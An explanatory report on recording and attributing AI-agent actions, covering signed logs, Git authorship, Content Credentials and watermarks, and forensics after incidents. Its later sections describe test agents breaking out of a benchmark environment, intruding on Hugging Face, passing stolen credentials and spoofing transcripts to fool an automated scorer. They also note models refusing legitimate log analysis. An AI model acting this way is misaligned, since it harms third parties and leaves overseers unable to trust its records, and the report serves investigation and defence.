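*A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) proposes a signed record for each action, with each record linked to the one before. Toraman notes that a valid record doesn't show that its inputs were true, that a named person approved the exact action beforehand, or that the action had its intended effect. Toraman also warns that readers can't tell from the records alone whether someone has removed the latest ones, and that registration doesn't prevent split views unless somebody monitors the log. Toraman's software did not yet produce all the fields that SCITT requires.

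Merkle proofs can show that nobody removed an entry from a log after a checkpoint covered it, but not that the gateway recorded every email. Kamimura (2026), in *Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)*, therefore goes too far by suggesting that they can show that a log is complete. Kamimura adds sequence numbers to reveal gaps, but these help only if the missing action received a number. The draft also lists tamper-evident storage among the requirements of Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, but Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that the article doesn't prescribe cryptographic protection.

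### What Agent Flight Recorder costs

Agent Flight Recorder is one of the few agent logging proposals with measured overhead. Bindschaedler and colleagues built a prototype that intercepts each tool call and writes a record with eight parts: the call the model proposed, the policy checks, any human approval, what actually ran, its effects, the sources the agent had read, the software versions, and any delegation from another agent. The record leaves out the model's reasoning.

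The prototype writes every record in a format that fixes the order of fields and the way numbers are written. A hash is computed from the exact bytes, so without these rules, two programs could write the same facts differently and get different hashes, making an unaltered record look altered.

The records form a hash chain. After every 100 records, the prototype builds a Merkle tree over them and hashes the tree's root together with the previous batch's hash. It then publishes the new 32-byte hash on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain so that no single party can rewrite it.

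Bindschaedler and colleagues added these parts one at a time and measured 10,000 simulated events with each version:

| Version | Median time per event | Slowest 1% of events took at least | Storage per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log | 20.3 µs | 30.7 µs | 272 bytes |
| Structured records | 6.0 µs | 10.0 µs | 476 bytes |
| With hash chain | 48.2 µs | 76.8 µs | 477 bytes |
| With Merkle trees | 48.8 µs | 4.1 ms | 512 bytes |
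| With blockchain | 47.6 µs | 30.0 ms | 512 bytes |

They report that the full system adds 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, but these are totals. Compared with a plain log, it added about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. Only 36 of those bytes came from the chain and trees, and the rest came from the more detailed records. The longer delays occur when the prototype closes a batch, and it could do some of that work in the background. None of these delays matter for an agent that waits seconds for a language model. On 38 events from real runs of SWE-agent, the full system added about 14 microseconds.

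The tests of tampering are less informative, because the mathematics already guarantees that an edit changes the hashes. They mainly confirm that the code works. The researchers edited, deleted or swapped entries at ten positions in a 10,000-event log. The hash chain alone detected every change except an edit or deletion of the last entry, which no later link covered. Adding the trees made those changes detectable too, and only the blockchain version exposed split views. There were no false alarms. The researchers note that detecting that a log was cut short after a break-in requires a copy on another machine.

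The structured records made searches far more precise. In one simulated incident, a text search of the plain log for policy checks returned 79 events, only one of them relevant, while a search of the structured records by field returned just that event. A company could get this benefit without cryptography.

The prototype can encrypt the content of each event with a separate key, so a company can give an auditor the keys to three events out of a thousand without revealing the others. But all the keys for a batch derive from one batch key, so an auditor who obtained that key through a court order could read the whole batch.

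### Blockchain or witnesses

Publishing a result on the blockchain costs money each time. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computation on a test network and estimated that 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $6,885 on Ethereum itself and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. With batches of that size and one event per second, up to 100 seconds of events would be unprotected at any time. Smaller batches shorten that period but cost more.

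Hanna's agent is much less busy and might take a day or more to fill a batch of 100, so her company would do better to publish a result every ten minutes, whether or not the batch is full. At the same assumed prices, that would cost about $120 a year on the cheaper network and more than $360,000 on Ethereum itself.

The argument for a blockchain is that companies in a dispute may never have agreed on a neutral witness. Anyone with the entry and its proof can check them against a public blockchain, and the published results survive if the company goes out of business. Bindschaedler and colleagues report that only their blockchain version allowed neutral verification, but they didn't test any version with outside witnesses or a timestamping service, so their finding isn't evidence that a blockchain works better than either. They accept that write-once storage is enough for a company's internal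 audits, and that companies that already share an auditor may find other methods cheaper and simpler.

Even with a blockchain, the supplier has to know which account belongs to Hanna's company, which the company announces separately. If the company gave its auditor one account and the supplier another, it could maintain two complete histories, and the blockchain would preserve both. Everyone therefore has to get the account from the same trustworthy place. This is easier than comparing every checkpoint because the company announces the account only once.

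A blockchain also stores only the published results. Somebody still has to keep the entries and proofs for as long as a dispute is possible. Somebody also has to notice if the company stops publishing on time, because it could otherwise delay publication and edit the unpublished entries first.

A blockchain probably adds very little for a company and a supplier that already do business together. The company could email the supplier a signed checkpoint every evening, and the supplier would have no motive to help it rewrite the log. If the company also wanted proof that the supplier had received each checkpoint, it could ask for a signed reply or use a timestamping service. A public record would be more useful for a shop that has never dealt with Hanna's company and receives an order from her browser agent, because the shop can't have arranged a witness in advance.

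## Marking who made a document, image or code change

Logs usually stay on the systems that produced them, but people copy, email and publish finished work. Whoever receives a document, image or piece of code often has only its byline to show who made it, and most bylines are easy to add or remove.

### Authors and signatures in Git

Most programmers track changes to code with a system called Git. Each saved change, or commit, includes a message, a hash of the previous commit, and an author's name and email address. Git copies the name and address from a settings file, so if Ines, a developer at Hanna's company, runs a coding agent on her laptop, the agent's commits will normally have her name on them.

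The author field is free text, so anyone can enter somebody else's name. This command would credit Hanna, who has never written any code:

```
git commit --author="Hanna <hanna@company.example>" -m "Fix rounding error"
```

Git doesn't check the name. GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, matches commits to accounts by email address, so the change could appear next to Hanna's profile picture. The author field in a Word document has the same weakness, because it comes from the program's settings and anyone can edit it.

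Uploading a commit to GitHub requires a credential, so GitHub can log which account uploaded it, whatever the author field contains. That log is better evidence than the author field, but if the agent uploads with Ines's credential, the log will have her name in it too.

Developers can sign their commits. The signature covers the files, the message, the author's name and the hash of the previous commit, so changing the author's name later invalidates the signature. GitHub marks the commit "Verified" if the key belongs to the committer's account.

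Many developers set Git to sign automatically and let a helper program store the key's password. An agent that runs `git commit` on Ines's laptop then produces a commit with her name, her valid signature and a "Verified" badge. As with Schneier's Alice, the signature proves only that her key was used. A hardware key that requires a touch for each signature would show that somebody was at the laptop, though not that they had read the code. It would be better to give the agent its own key and account, and no access to hers.

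Signatures can also disappear when a team accepts a change. GitHub can combine several commits into one and sign it with its own key. The signature in the project's main history then shows that the merge happened on GitHub, so an investigator has to find the original commits to see who signed them.

### Co-author lines, bot accounts and line records

Developers have several ways to mark an AI's contribution:

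| Mark | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Co-author line | An AI took some part in the commit | Anyone can add or delete it before signing |
| Bot account | Which agent uploaded the commit | It misses AI code that a person pasted in |
| Disclosure tag or note | The contributor reported using AI | It depends on the contributor |
| Line record | Which lines an agent inserted | The coding tool usually writes it |

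A co-author line is text at the end of a commit message, such as "Co-authored-by: Claude". Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, adds one by default, but users can turn this off. The line looks the same whether the agent wrote the whole change or corrected one comma.

A bot account gives stronger evidence because the hosting site authenticates it. GitHub's hosted Copilot agent used a bot account when it launched in 2025, and its commits named Copilot as the author and the person who assigned the task as co-author.

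Giving an AI agent its own account can weaken a rule that two people must see every change. Suppose Ines tells the agent to write some code and then approves it herself. GitHub's records would show two accounts, but only one person would have read the code. The company should treat whoever assigned the task as an author and require somebody else's approval.

Line records are more detailed. Agent Trace, an open format that the coding-tool company Cursor proposed in early 2026, labels ranges of lines as the work of a human, an AI, a mixture of the two or an unknown source. A simplified record might look like this:

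```
file: src/invoice.py
  lines 12-40   ai      session 0412
  lines 41-44   human
```

The coding tool can identify what it inserted, but the record has to be updated after later edits. If Ines rewrites half of line 20, or a formatting program moves the whole block, somebody has to decide whether the label still applies. Another project, Git AI, stores its line records in Git notes, which are attached to commits. Anyone with write access can change a note without changing the commit, so a signature on the commit doesn't protect the note.

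### The Linux kernel's disclosure tag

The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, tried a disclosure tag in 2026 and dropped it within the year. The rule that came with Linux 7.0, in Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, asked contributors to add a line with the agent's name and model version. Its example was:

```
Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse
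```

The last two words are names of code-checking tools. The rule also forbade agents from adding a "Signed-off-by" line, which contributors use to certify that they have the right to submit the code. Only a human can legally certify this, and that person takes full responsibility for the contribution.

In July, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* proposed shortening the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM", because naming the model gave software companies free advertising and added little useful information. The project adopted the change. The advertising complaint is understandable, but the shorter tag was less useful to investigators, who could no longer search for a model version's commits if it turned out to make a particular kind of mistake. Ryabitsev (2026) suggested on the kernel mailing list that the tag could instead list what the model had done, such as "design, codegen, tests".

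Another developer, Jeff Layton, wanted to remove the tag altogether. In an email quoted in Pinchart (2026), Layton argued that not everyone followed the rule and that nobody had made clear why the project wanted the information.

Figures from the autumn support his first point. About 10% of the 18,533 non-merge commits in Linux 7.3, up to its seventh release candidate, had the tag, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). Developers believed that AI use was much more common. Many contributors hadn't heard of the requirement, and others deliberately left the tag out.

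Nobody knows what share of commits AI has helped with. If it were half, and every tag were correct, AI would have helped with 44% of the untagged commits, so a missing tag would be almost no evidence that a person had worked alone.

The maintainers decided to drop the tag at a summit in Prague on 8 October. They still want to know how contributors made a patch, according to an LWN report quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026). Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) therefore overstates how complete the decision was. The suggestion at the summit was for contributors to give this information in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. By early November the Linux kernel documentation no longer mentioned the tag, but agents still could not sign off on code.

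Information in a cover letter reaches the reviewer, who may need it most, but someone who finds a bug in 2029 and has only the Git history must first find the email. LPAR argues that people will not readily be able to tell whether AI-generated code introduced a defect. This is a fair complaint about the new arrangement, but tags on one commit in ten could not have answered the question either.

In the mailing-list debate that Linuxiac reports, Pinchart argued that clear expectations about AI are still necessary even if some people ignore them. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, responded by defending AI tools, saying that what matters is whether developers understand their code. They are partly arguing about different things. A rule that makes the human contributor responsible establishes who answers for a bug, which is probably what the kernel needs most, but it doesn't record who or what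 wrote the code.

Torvalds himself, for example, posted patches in October for which Anthropic's Claude Code had written the implementation, the tests and the first documentation under his direction, according to a New Stack report relayed by Slashdot. He ran the benchmarks himself. A "Signed-off-by" line with his name would correctly show who is responsible for the patches, but readers know how he and the agent divided the work only because he described it.

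Kubernetes, a large project for managing servers, requires contributors to disclose AI assistance but doesn't let them list an AI as co-author or add an "assisted-by" line, according to an LWN summary in another message on the kernel mailing list. A researcher who counted these credits in the project's Git history would therefore find few or none, however much AI its contributors used.

### VS Code credits Copilot by mistake

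The opposite error occurred in 2026, when Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, automatically added "Co-authored-by: Copilot" to developers' commits even when they had not used Copilot, according to TechRadar's *'That is unacceptable in a professional development workflow'*. Developers complained, and Microsoft reversed the change in version 1.119. TechRadar does not report how many commits were mislabeled.

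Reversing the change stops new errors but doesn't correct old commits. Commits form a hash chain, so removing a line from one message changes the hash of every later commit. Teams avoid rewriting shared history because it disrupts everyone else's copies, so many of the false lines have probably stayed. A developer who signs commits automatically may have signed one containing a false line, and removing the line would invalidate that signature.

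An editor could avoid this by adding the line only if it had a record of the AI inserting text that was still in the commit. It should also show the line to the developer before saving.

### From source code to a built program

Most people never see a program's commits. They download a finished program that a build service has assembled from the source code. An attacker who tampers with that service can add something that isn't in the source.

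SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), in-toto and Sigstore address this problem, and projects often use them together. SLSA sets out what a trustworthy build should record and how well the build service should protect the record. In-toto provides a format for signed statements about software. Sigstore provides a way to sign them. For version 2.4 of an invoicing program, a simplified record could look like this:

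```
program:  invoice-app-2.4   sha256: 5d41a9...
source:   company/invoice-app, commit 8c1f20...
steps:    release.yml
builder:  GitHub Actions
```

A customer hashes the downloaded program and compares the result with the first line. If the two match and the signature is valid, the named service has attested that it built this exact program from commit 8c1f20. SLSA's first build level requires only that the record exist. The second requires a hosted build service to sign it, and the third also requires that service to keep its signing key away from the build steps, so that a malicious step can't sign a false record.

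In-toto can also cover a longer process. The project's owner lists the steps, such as testing and packaging, and who may perform each one. Whoever performs a step signs hashes of its inputs and outputs. A checker can then confirm that the released package is the one that passed the tests.

With Sigstore, the signer logs in through an existing identity provider and gets a certificate that lasts about ten minutes. The certificate contains the signer's identity, which can be an email address or an automated build process. Sigstore records the signature in a public transparency log, so developers don't have to guard a key for years. But if an agent signs through a person's login, the certificate contains that person's email address.

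None of these records identifies who wrote the source. If an agent made commit 8c1f20 under Ines's name, the build record will correctly point to that commit, but the commit will name the wrong author. SLSA added requirements for source repositories in late 2025, and the highest level calls for review by two people. A repository can enforce this only by checking accounts, so the requirement still depends on agents having their own accounts.

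In March 2024 the engineer Andres Freund discovered a backdoor in xz, a compression library that many Linux systems use. Someone using the name Jia Tan had contributed to xz for more than two years, become a maintainer and released the malicious versions. Part of the attack was in the release packages but not in the Git repository, and a build record could have exposed that difference. Other parts were in the repository under Jia Tan's name. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was, and even a perfect build record would not have identified them.

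### How Content Credentials work

For images, video and audio, the most widely supported marks are Content Credentials. The specification comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. Suppose a designer at Hanna's company generates a product picture with an AI tool and then crops it:

1. The AI tool writes assertions, which are statements about the picture. One might state that a trained model created it, and another contains a hash of the image data.
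2. The tool lists the hashes of these assertions in a claim, together with its own name, and signs the claim.
3. It packs the assertions, claim and signature into a manifest and embeds the manifest in the file.
4. When the designer crops the picture, the editing program adds a second manifest. This one records the crop and refers to the original picture as an "ingredient".
5. A reader's software recomputes the hashes and checks the signatures.
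6. It then checks whether each signer's certificate comes from an authority on C2PA's trust list.

The trust list matters because anyone can make a certificate. A forger could sign a picture with a homemade certificate in the name of a famous newspaper. The hashes and signature would be correct, but the reader's software should report that it doesn't recognise the signer.

Since version 2.0 of the specification, the signer has been hardware or software rather than a person. A person's name can go in an additional identity assertion. The manifest can therefore be good evidence that a certain AI tool made the picture, but it doesn't by itself show who asked for it. If the designer's agent had operated both programs through her account, the manifests could look identical.

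The signature also supports some assertions better than others. The editing program can detect a crop, but it can't verify a caption that a user typed. The specification separates assertions that the signing product made from those it gathered elsewhere, and readers should trust the gathered ones less.

### Adoption, stripping and a false photograph

Several large companies have adopted the format. Leica sold the first camera with built-in credentials in 2023, OpenAI began attaching them to its generated images in 2024, and Google's Pixel 10 phones have attached them to photographs since 2025. More devices and programs can now write credentials, but that doesn't establish what share of the pictures online still have them.

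Websites often remove embedded data when they shrink a picture or protect the user's location, and a screenshot creates a new file without the original's manifest. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight social media platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in the description. The test used one video and measured only what viewers saw. A platform could have kept the data without displaying it, so the result doesn't show how often platforms remove it. It does suggest that readers should draw no conclusion from a missing label.

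One remedy is to store a copy of the manifest online and link the picture to it with an invisible watermark. The link can survive a screenshot, but it works only if the watermark also survives editing and somebody keeps the online copy available.

Valid credentials can also be false. In September 2025 a photographer, Adam Horshack, found a way to make Nikon's Z6III camera sign an image it had not taken. The camera's multiple-exposure mode could combine a new shot with an existing picture from the memory card, and the camera signed the result. Horshack could make the new shot contribute almost nothing. Nikon suspended its authenticity service and revoked the certificates it had issued.

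The signature and certificate had worked as designed, and the error was in the claim the camera signed. Revoking the certificates was the right response, but it cast doubt on genuine photographs from the same cameras. A forger doesn't need a bug, since they can photograph a fake picture on a screen and the camera can accurately sign the result as a photograph it took.

### A hidden signal in each agent's text

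When someone pastes a paragraph from an agent's report into an email, any record embedded in the report stays behind. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue that investigators can still partly recover who was responsible when ordinary logs are missing. They propose one method, implicit execution tracing, for text that several agents wrote together.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing from a list of possible tokens with different probabilities. In this method, each agent has a secret key that slightly raises the probability of some tokens and lowers that of others. The favoured tokens change with the preceding words, so the agent doesn't overuse a few of them, and a reader shouldn't notice any difference.

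An auditor has a register of all the keys. For each token, the auditor's program computes a score for every agent, which tends to be higher if that agent's key was in use. One token reveals very little, so the program averages the scores over a window of w tokens:

```
f(t, a) = [ x_t(a) + x_(t+1)(a) + ... + x_(t+w-1)(a) ] / w
```

Here x_t(a) is the score of token t for agent a. In an invented example, agent A averages 0.30 over the first hundred tokens and agent B averages 0.02, while over the next hundred they average 0.01 and 0.28. The program would place the switch from A to B at about token 100. It finds such switches by tracking the gap between the two highest-scoring agents.

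Nian, Cao and colleagues tested this with four to six agents that passed work along in three different patterns. The method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. Two language models that tried to separate the agents from the text alone managed at most 32%. A statistical method that used no hidden signal and compared the text with a prototype for each agent reached 73% to 77%. Two older watermarking methods, adapted to give each agent its own key, reached 74% to 84%. The new method's lead over these three methods is much smaller than its lead over the language models. In a 500-token report, the new method would still attribute roughly 65 to 90 tokens to the wrong agent.

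The signal did little or no harm to the text in tests. Adding it did not significantly change the agents' accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems.

A second experiment asked which agent had caused a failure. It used different transcripts and three ways of getting a language model to find the culprit:

| | Agents' names in the transcript | Names removed |
|---|---|---|
| Without the hidden signal | 35–54% correct | 0–4% correct |
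| With the hidden signal | 33–54% correct | 22–24% correct |

The last figure is far below 82%, but the two measure different things. Finding who wrote a passage is easier than finding whose mistake ruined the result, and the language models often named the wrong agent even when every name was present. The near-zero scores are also unsurprising, since a model can hardly name the right agent from a transcript without names. The signal recovered about half of the accuracy lost when the names were removed. That could help an investigator decide where to look first, but the answers were still wrong more than three times in four, which is too often to justify blaming anyone.

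The method also requires every agent to add its signal while it writes, so a company that rents a model usually needs the vendor's help. Heavy rewriting gradually destroys the signal, and Nian, Cao and colleagues did not test attempts to remove or forge it. A short email such as "We accept the new price" would contain too few tokens to identify its writer.

Text watermarks are of little use for marking an agent's actions. *TRACE* (2026) points out that software turns an agent's decisions into structured records, such as a tool's name and its arguments, and loses most of the tokens that would carry a watermark. *TRACE* therefore puts the watermark in the sequence of actions. This is difficult because an agent often has only one sensible next step, and pushing it towards another would spoil the task.

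*TrajMark* (2026) does something similar for coding agents by altering some of their requests to read files before the requests run. As with the MACs that protect some logs, anyone who can check a mark can also forge one, and the forger can give it any label. Such marks could help a company sort out its own agents' records, but they could not settle a dispute with a supplier.

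## Finding out who acted after an incident

In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, found an intruder in its production systems. It could tell that AI agents were carrying out the attack, but not who was running them. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents have to exploit software flaws. Some of the agents had broken out of the test environment. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but neither company realised until four days later that they were both investigating the same incident.

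An investigation into a break-in follows much the same order as one into Hanna's email:

1. Preserve the records before stopping or rebuilding any system.
2. List every program and organisation that wrote a record.
3. Put the records on one clock, and connect the different names for the same thing.
4. Match the records in both directions.
5. Write down the rival explanations and look for evidence that separates them.
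6. State what remains unresolved.

### Preserving the records

Stopping an agent can destroy evidence. Killing its process loses whatever the harness hadn't yet saved, and reinstalling the software may delete the log. But an agent left running can do more harm. A company can usually revoke the agent's credentials first, then copy its logs, settings and memory before shutting it down. The company should also ask its mail service and model provider to suspend automatic deletion.

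OpenAI faced this problem twice. On 5 July it found signs of an administrator-level break-in on Artifactory, a server from which its test agents installed software packages. It took the server offline, preserved the storage and brought up a replacement the next day. The replacement started without the messages that agents had left for one another on the old server. OpenAI could still determine that the agents first wrote to the old server on 20 April, presumably from the preserved storage.

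Agents soon set up another message board on the new server. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a review by researchers from the AI safety research organisations METR and Redwood Research, relied on a copy of this board that OpenAI made on 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended. By 19 July, agents had administrator access to the systems that held the board. METR thinks it unlikely that they altered the messages in any important way, but can't rule it out. An earlier copy would have removed this doubt, but OpenAI didn't yet know that it needed one.

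Hugging Face collected some of its best evidence while it was still stopping the attack. It retrieved some of the agents' logs from a sandbox outside both companies that the agents had used as a base.

### Who wrote each record

The investigators had at least five kinds of record:

| Record | What it contained | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's platform logs | Activity on its own servers | They couldn't show which agent was using a stolen credential |
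| Agents' logs on the outside sandbox | Commands the agents ran | The agents had full control of the sandbox |
| OpenAI's transcripts | Each agent's actions and reasoning | Some parts were missing or false |
| Copy of the message board | Messages and files that agents shared | Agents chose their own names |
| Files in a third-party storage account | Credentials and attack code | Anyone with the leaked login could have added files |

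Hugging Face based its *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) mainly on logs from the outside sandbox. Hugging Face linked these logs to individual commands and to the agents' submissions to the test, then compared them with its own platform logs. The summary, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July.

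The comparison matters because the agents could have edited anything on the sandbox. Such edits would hardly matter where Hugging Face's own servers logged the same event. But Hugging Face may have had no second record of work the agents did entirely on the sandbox, such as preparing a malicious file. The 17,600 actions include only those Hugging Face could recover, so the true total is probably higher.

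### One clock and one set of names

If the mail server records times in UTC and Hanna's laptop records them in British Summer Time, the same email appears at 15:12 in one log and 16:12 in the other. An investigator can measure the difference by comparing the timestamps of a few events that are certainly in both logs.

METR had a harder problem because its transcripts had start and end times but no times for individual actions. The reviewers estimated those times and checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions.

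Records can disagree about timing even when they all use UTC. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) notes that Hugging Face puts the first recovered command with full control of the outside sandbox at 04:01 on 9 July. OpenAI's table shows the agents first running code on what appears to be the same sandbox at 08:30, with full control first confirmed at 11:34. One company may have had earlier logs than the other, or they may have counted different things as the first command. Someone would have to find the same command in both records to tell which.

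Two investigators can also interpret the same event differently. OpenAI puts the first write to the new message board at 16:01 on 8 July. METR's account suggests that an agent was only testing whether it could create directories at about that time, and that it posted its first real message roughly seven hours later. The server's log shows that the agent created a directory, but investigators need the agent's reasoning to tell whether it was running a test or posting a message.

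The agents' names also caused confusion. One agent called itself PHASEONE10841 after its task, and a second agent with the same task also chose a name beginning with PHASEONE. METR at first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a joint project, and learned only on its third visit to OpenAI that it referred to an agent. Investigators should keep a list linking every self-chosen name, account and session identifier to a particular run, with the evidence for each link.

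### Matching in both directions

This step repeats Dai and colleagues' checks for omissions and fabrications in a harness's record, by hand if necessary. A mismatch can also have an innocent explanation. Hanna herself may have sent an email that appears only in the mail server's log, and an email that appears only in the harness log may have failed to send.

To check for omissions, METR took a random sample of 100 messages from the board and looked for the action that wrote each one. It concluded that the agents in its dataset wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages. However, most of the transcripts were missing a little of their agent's activity, partly because the agents' containers had reset. Overall, METR thinks it had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

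The second check, matching the transcripts to what the agents actually ran, was much weaker. Some agents had found a way to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (roughly 7%). In one test, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript shows the output "SPOOFTEST". The agents seem to have done this to fool the benchmark's automated scorer, not human investigators.

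All the false entries METR found were small tests and easy to recognise. But it found them by having an AI model read the transcripts, so it could have missed subtler ones. A separate log of which programs ran, stored where the agents couldn't access it, would have been a better check.

OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate these records affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. The statement is from a passage about training and may concern different logs. If it also covers the July transcripts, it is hard to reconcile with METR's finding.

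### How the two investigations met

Identifying OpenAI's agents required matching records from both companies. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about unusual activity linked to Artifactory. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run but had no sign yet of a connection with Hugging Face.

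On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files preserved from the third-party storage account and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack, and that it had found the same storage account and the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) says his favourite detail is that OpenAI learned it was responsible by asking for help with the credentials.

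None of the three matches was conclusive alone. The agents had found the storage account's login in a public archive of leaked text, so a stranger could also have used the account. Two thieves could have stolen the same Hugging Face credentials. The hostname was harder to explain, because an outsider would have had little reason to use the name of a server in OpenAI's research environment. Somebody trying to frame OpenAI might have planted it, but that person would also have needed the same account and credentials. All three matches together were very unlikely to be a coincidence, and OpenAI's transcripts of the attack later removed the remaining doubt.

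An investigator who finds another organisation's hostname or account in the records should contact that organisation early, because identifying who acted may require both organisations' logs.

### Four possible actors

Before settling on an explanation, investigators should work out what the records would contain under each of the others. For Hanna's email:

| Explanation | Evidence to look for |
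|---|---|
| Her agent sent it | A request to send the email in the model provider's copy of that agent's session, just before the server's entry |
| Another agent sent it | The same kind of request in a different session |
| Hanna sent it | No such request in any agent's session, and a server entry from her phone or mail program |
| An intruder sent it | A sign-in from an unknown machine, or a stolen token in use there |

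The first row would also fit an email that hidden text in the supplier's message had caused.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) correctly identified the attacker as a system of AI agents. It did not establish which model the agents used, but suggested either a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open-weight model. The actual cause was a test that had gone wrong at an AI developer, which neither possibility covered.

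OpenAI had more reason to think of this. On 27 June, an alert had led its responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. After a second alert on 5 July, responders found an unauthorised user and plugins that could run commands on the server. But the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know that the message board existed or understand why it mattered.

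Both alerts came before the attack on Hugging Face, so they couldn't have shown who carried it out, but they did show that OpenAI's agents would break into the systems around them. When Hugging Face described an attack by unknown AI agents on 16 July, OpenAI should have considered that its own agents might be responsible. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

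Shared credentials made it harder to tell the agents apart. Many of OpenAI's research workloads used one Artifactory credential by design. In early July OpenAI removed the credential from new workloads, but this didn't give each agent its own identity. According to Willison's timeline, the agents built their next message board through a part of Artifactory that required no sign-in. METR had to use the transcripts to work out which agent wrote which message.

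Agents also passed stolen credentials to one another. One found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. If Hugging Face's logs recorded the account behind each request, any requests agents made with these credentials would have appeared under the names of users who had not made them. On 19 July a different internal OpenAI model found a signing key that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential. An investigator who assumed that only one agent had used the key would have attributed some of the activity to the wrong agent.

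Hugging Face's summary refers to "the agent" throughout, but METR found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board had joined the attack. Hundreds of agents sharing credentials and a base could easily look like one agent to Hugging Face.

METR attributes about 95% of the agents involved to an internal research model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, but can't rule out a small contribution from other models. Sol's share was 10% (122 of 1,196) in the main set of transcripts, which OpenAI selected by searching for use of the message board, so the split depends somewhat on what counts as involvement.

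These shares also don't measure what each model did. OpenAI attributes the main chain of the attack to the internal model, but one Sol agent separately got a Hugging Face server to run its code, and others copied rows from private datasets.

### Using AI to read the records

Many of METR's transcripts were millions of tokens long, and three people had six days at OpenAI to study them. They delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The analysis agents missed a large amount of data in an early chart and invented differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. METR noticed no deliberate lies but isn't confident it would have detected them. Investigators who can choose their analysis model should use one from another developer.

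The commercial models that Hugging Face tried first refused much of the log analysis because the logs were full of attack commands. Forlini (2026) identifies these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines, so it also avoided sending the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company. It advises others to have such a model ready before an incident.

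A narrower use of AI is to trace one action to the earlier text behind it. Suppose investigators have established that Hanna's agent accepted the price rise. They may want to know where the 8% came from or what allowed the agent to accept, and the answers may be in different messages. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses the investigators' question to find the step where the relevant information or permission first appeared, and the later steps that carried it to the action.

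The method doesn't need access to the model that acted. It gives a small open-weight model the history and two versions of the action, the real one and one without the detail in question, such as replying without accepting a price. It then measures how strongly each token in the history affects the small model's preference for the real action. Tokens related to the question get extra weight:

```
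w_i = a_i × exp(r_i / τ)
score of a step = (w_1 + w_2 + ... + w_n) / √n
```

Here a_i is the effect of token i, r_i is its similarity to the question, and n is the number of tokens scored in the step. Dividing by √n reduces the advantage of long steps. The setting τ controls how much similarity counts. At τ = 0.1, which worked best for two of the three small models, a token whose similarity is 0.1 higher than another's gets about 2.7 times the weight when their effects are equal.

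If all three small models rank the same step first, the method returns it as the source. If they disagree, another language model chooses among the steps that any of the three ranked in its top three.

Liu and colleagues wrote a benchmark of 1,396 questions about simulated agent runs. The questions cover which policy an action was based on, where a detail came from, how a failure spread and what led to unsafe behaviour. GPT-5.6 proposed the answers and people checked them. On the 1,041 questions in the main test, the method Liu and colleagues tested found the right source 64.5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the commercial models they tried, did so 60.4% of the time. Both recovered the complete set of intermediate steps only about 30% of the time.

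The method's ranking of sources depends on the question asked. In a test on 40 runs, Liu and colleagues kept the history and the action the same but asked about a different aspect of the action. The original source fell well down the ranking, and the source for the new question rose.

The method still named the wrong source in more than one case out of three, which is too often to support a finding of fault. It did worse on an existing benchmark of failures in groups of agents, where it named the responsible agent in 46% to 59% of cases and the exact step in 16% to 24%. The runs in the main test were also short, averaging about 40 steps or passages, an estimate based on the computation that one of the comparison methods needed.

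The method ranks the steps in whatever history it is given. If the harness never saved the supplier's message, another step will rank first, and the ranking will not show that the true source is missing. A false entry like those in METR's transcripts could distort the ranking in the same way.

Liu and colleagues warn that their traces describe evidence in the visible history and do not establish what happened inside the model or which people are responsible. Investigators can use the traces to decide which passages to read first, then read those passages themselves.

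### What remained unresolved

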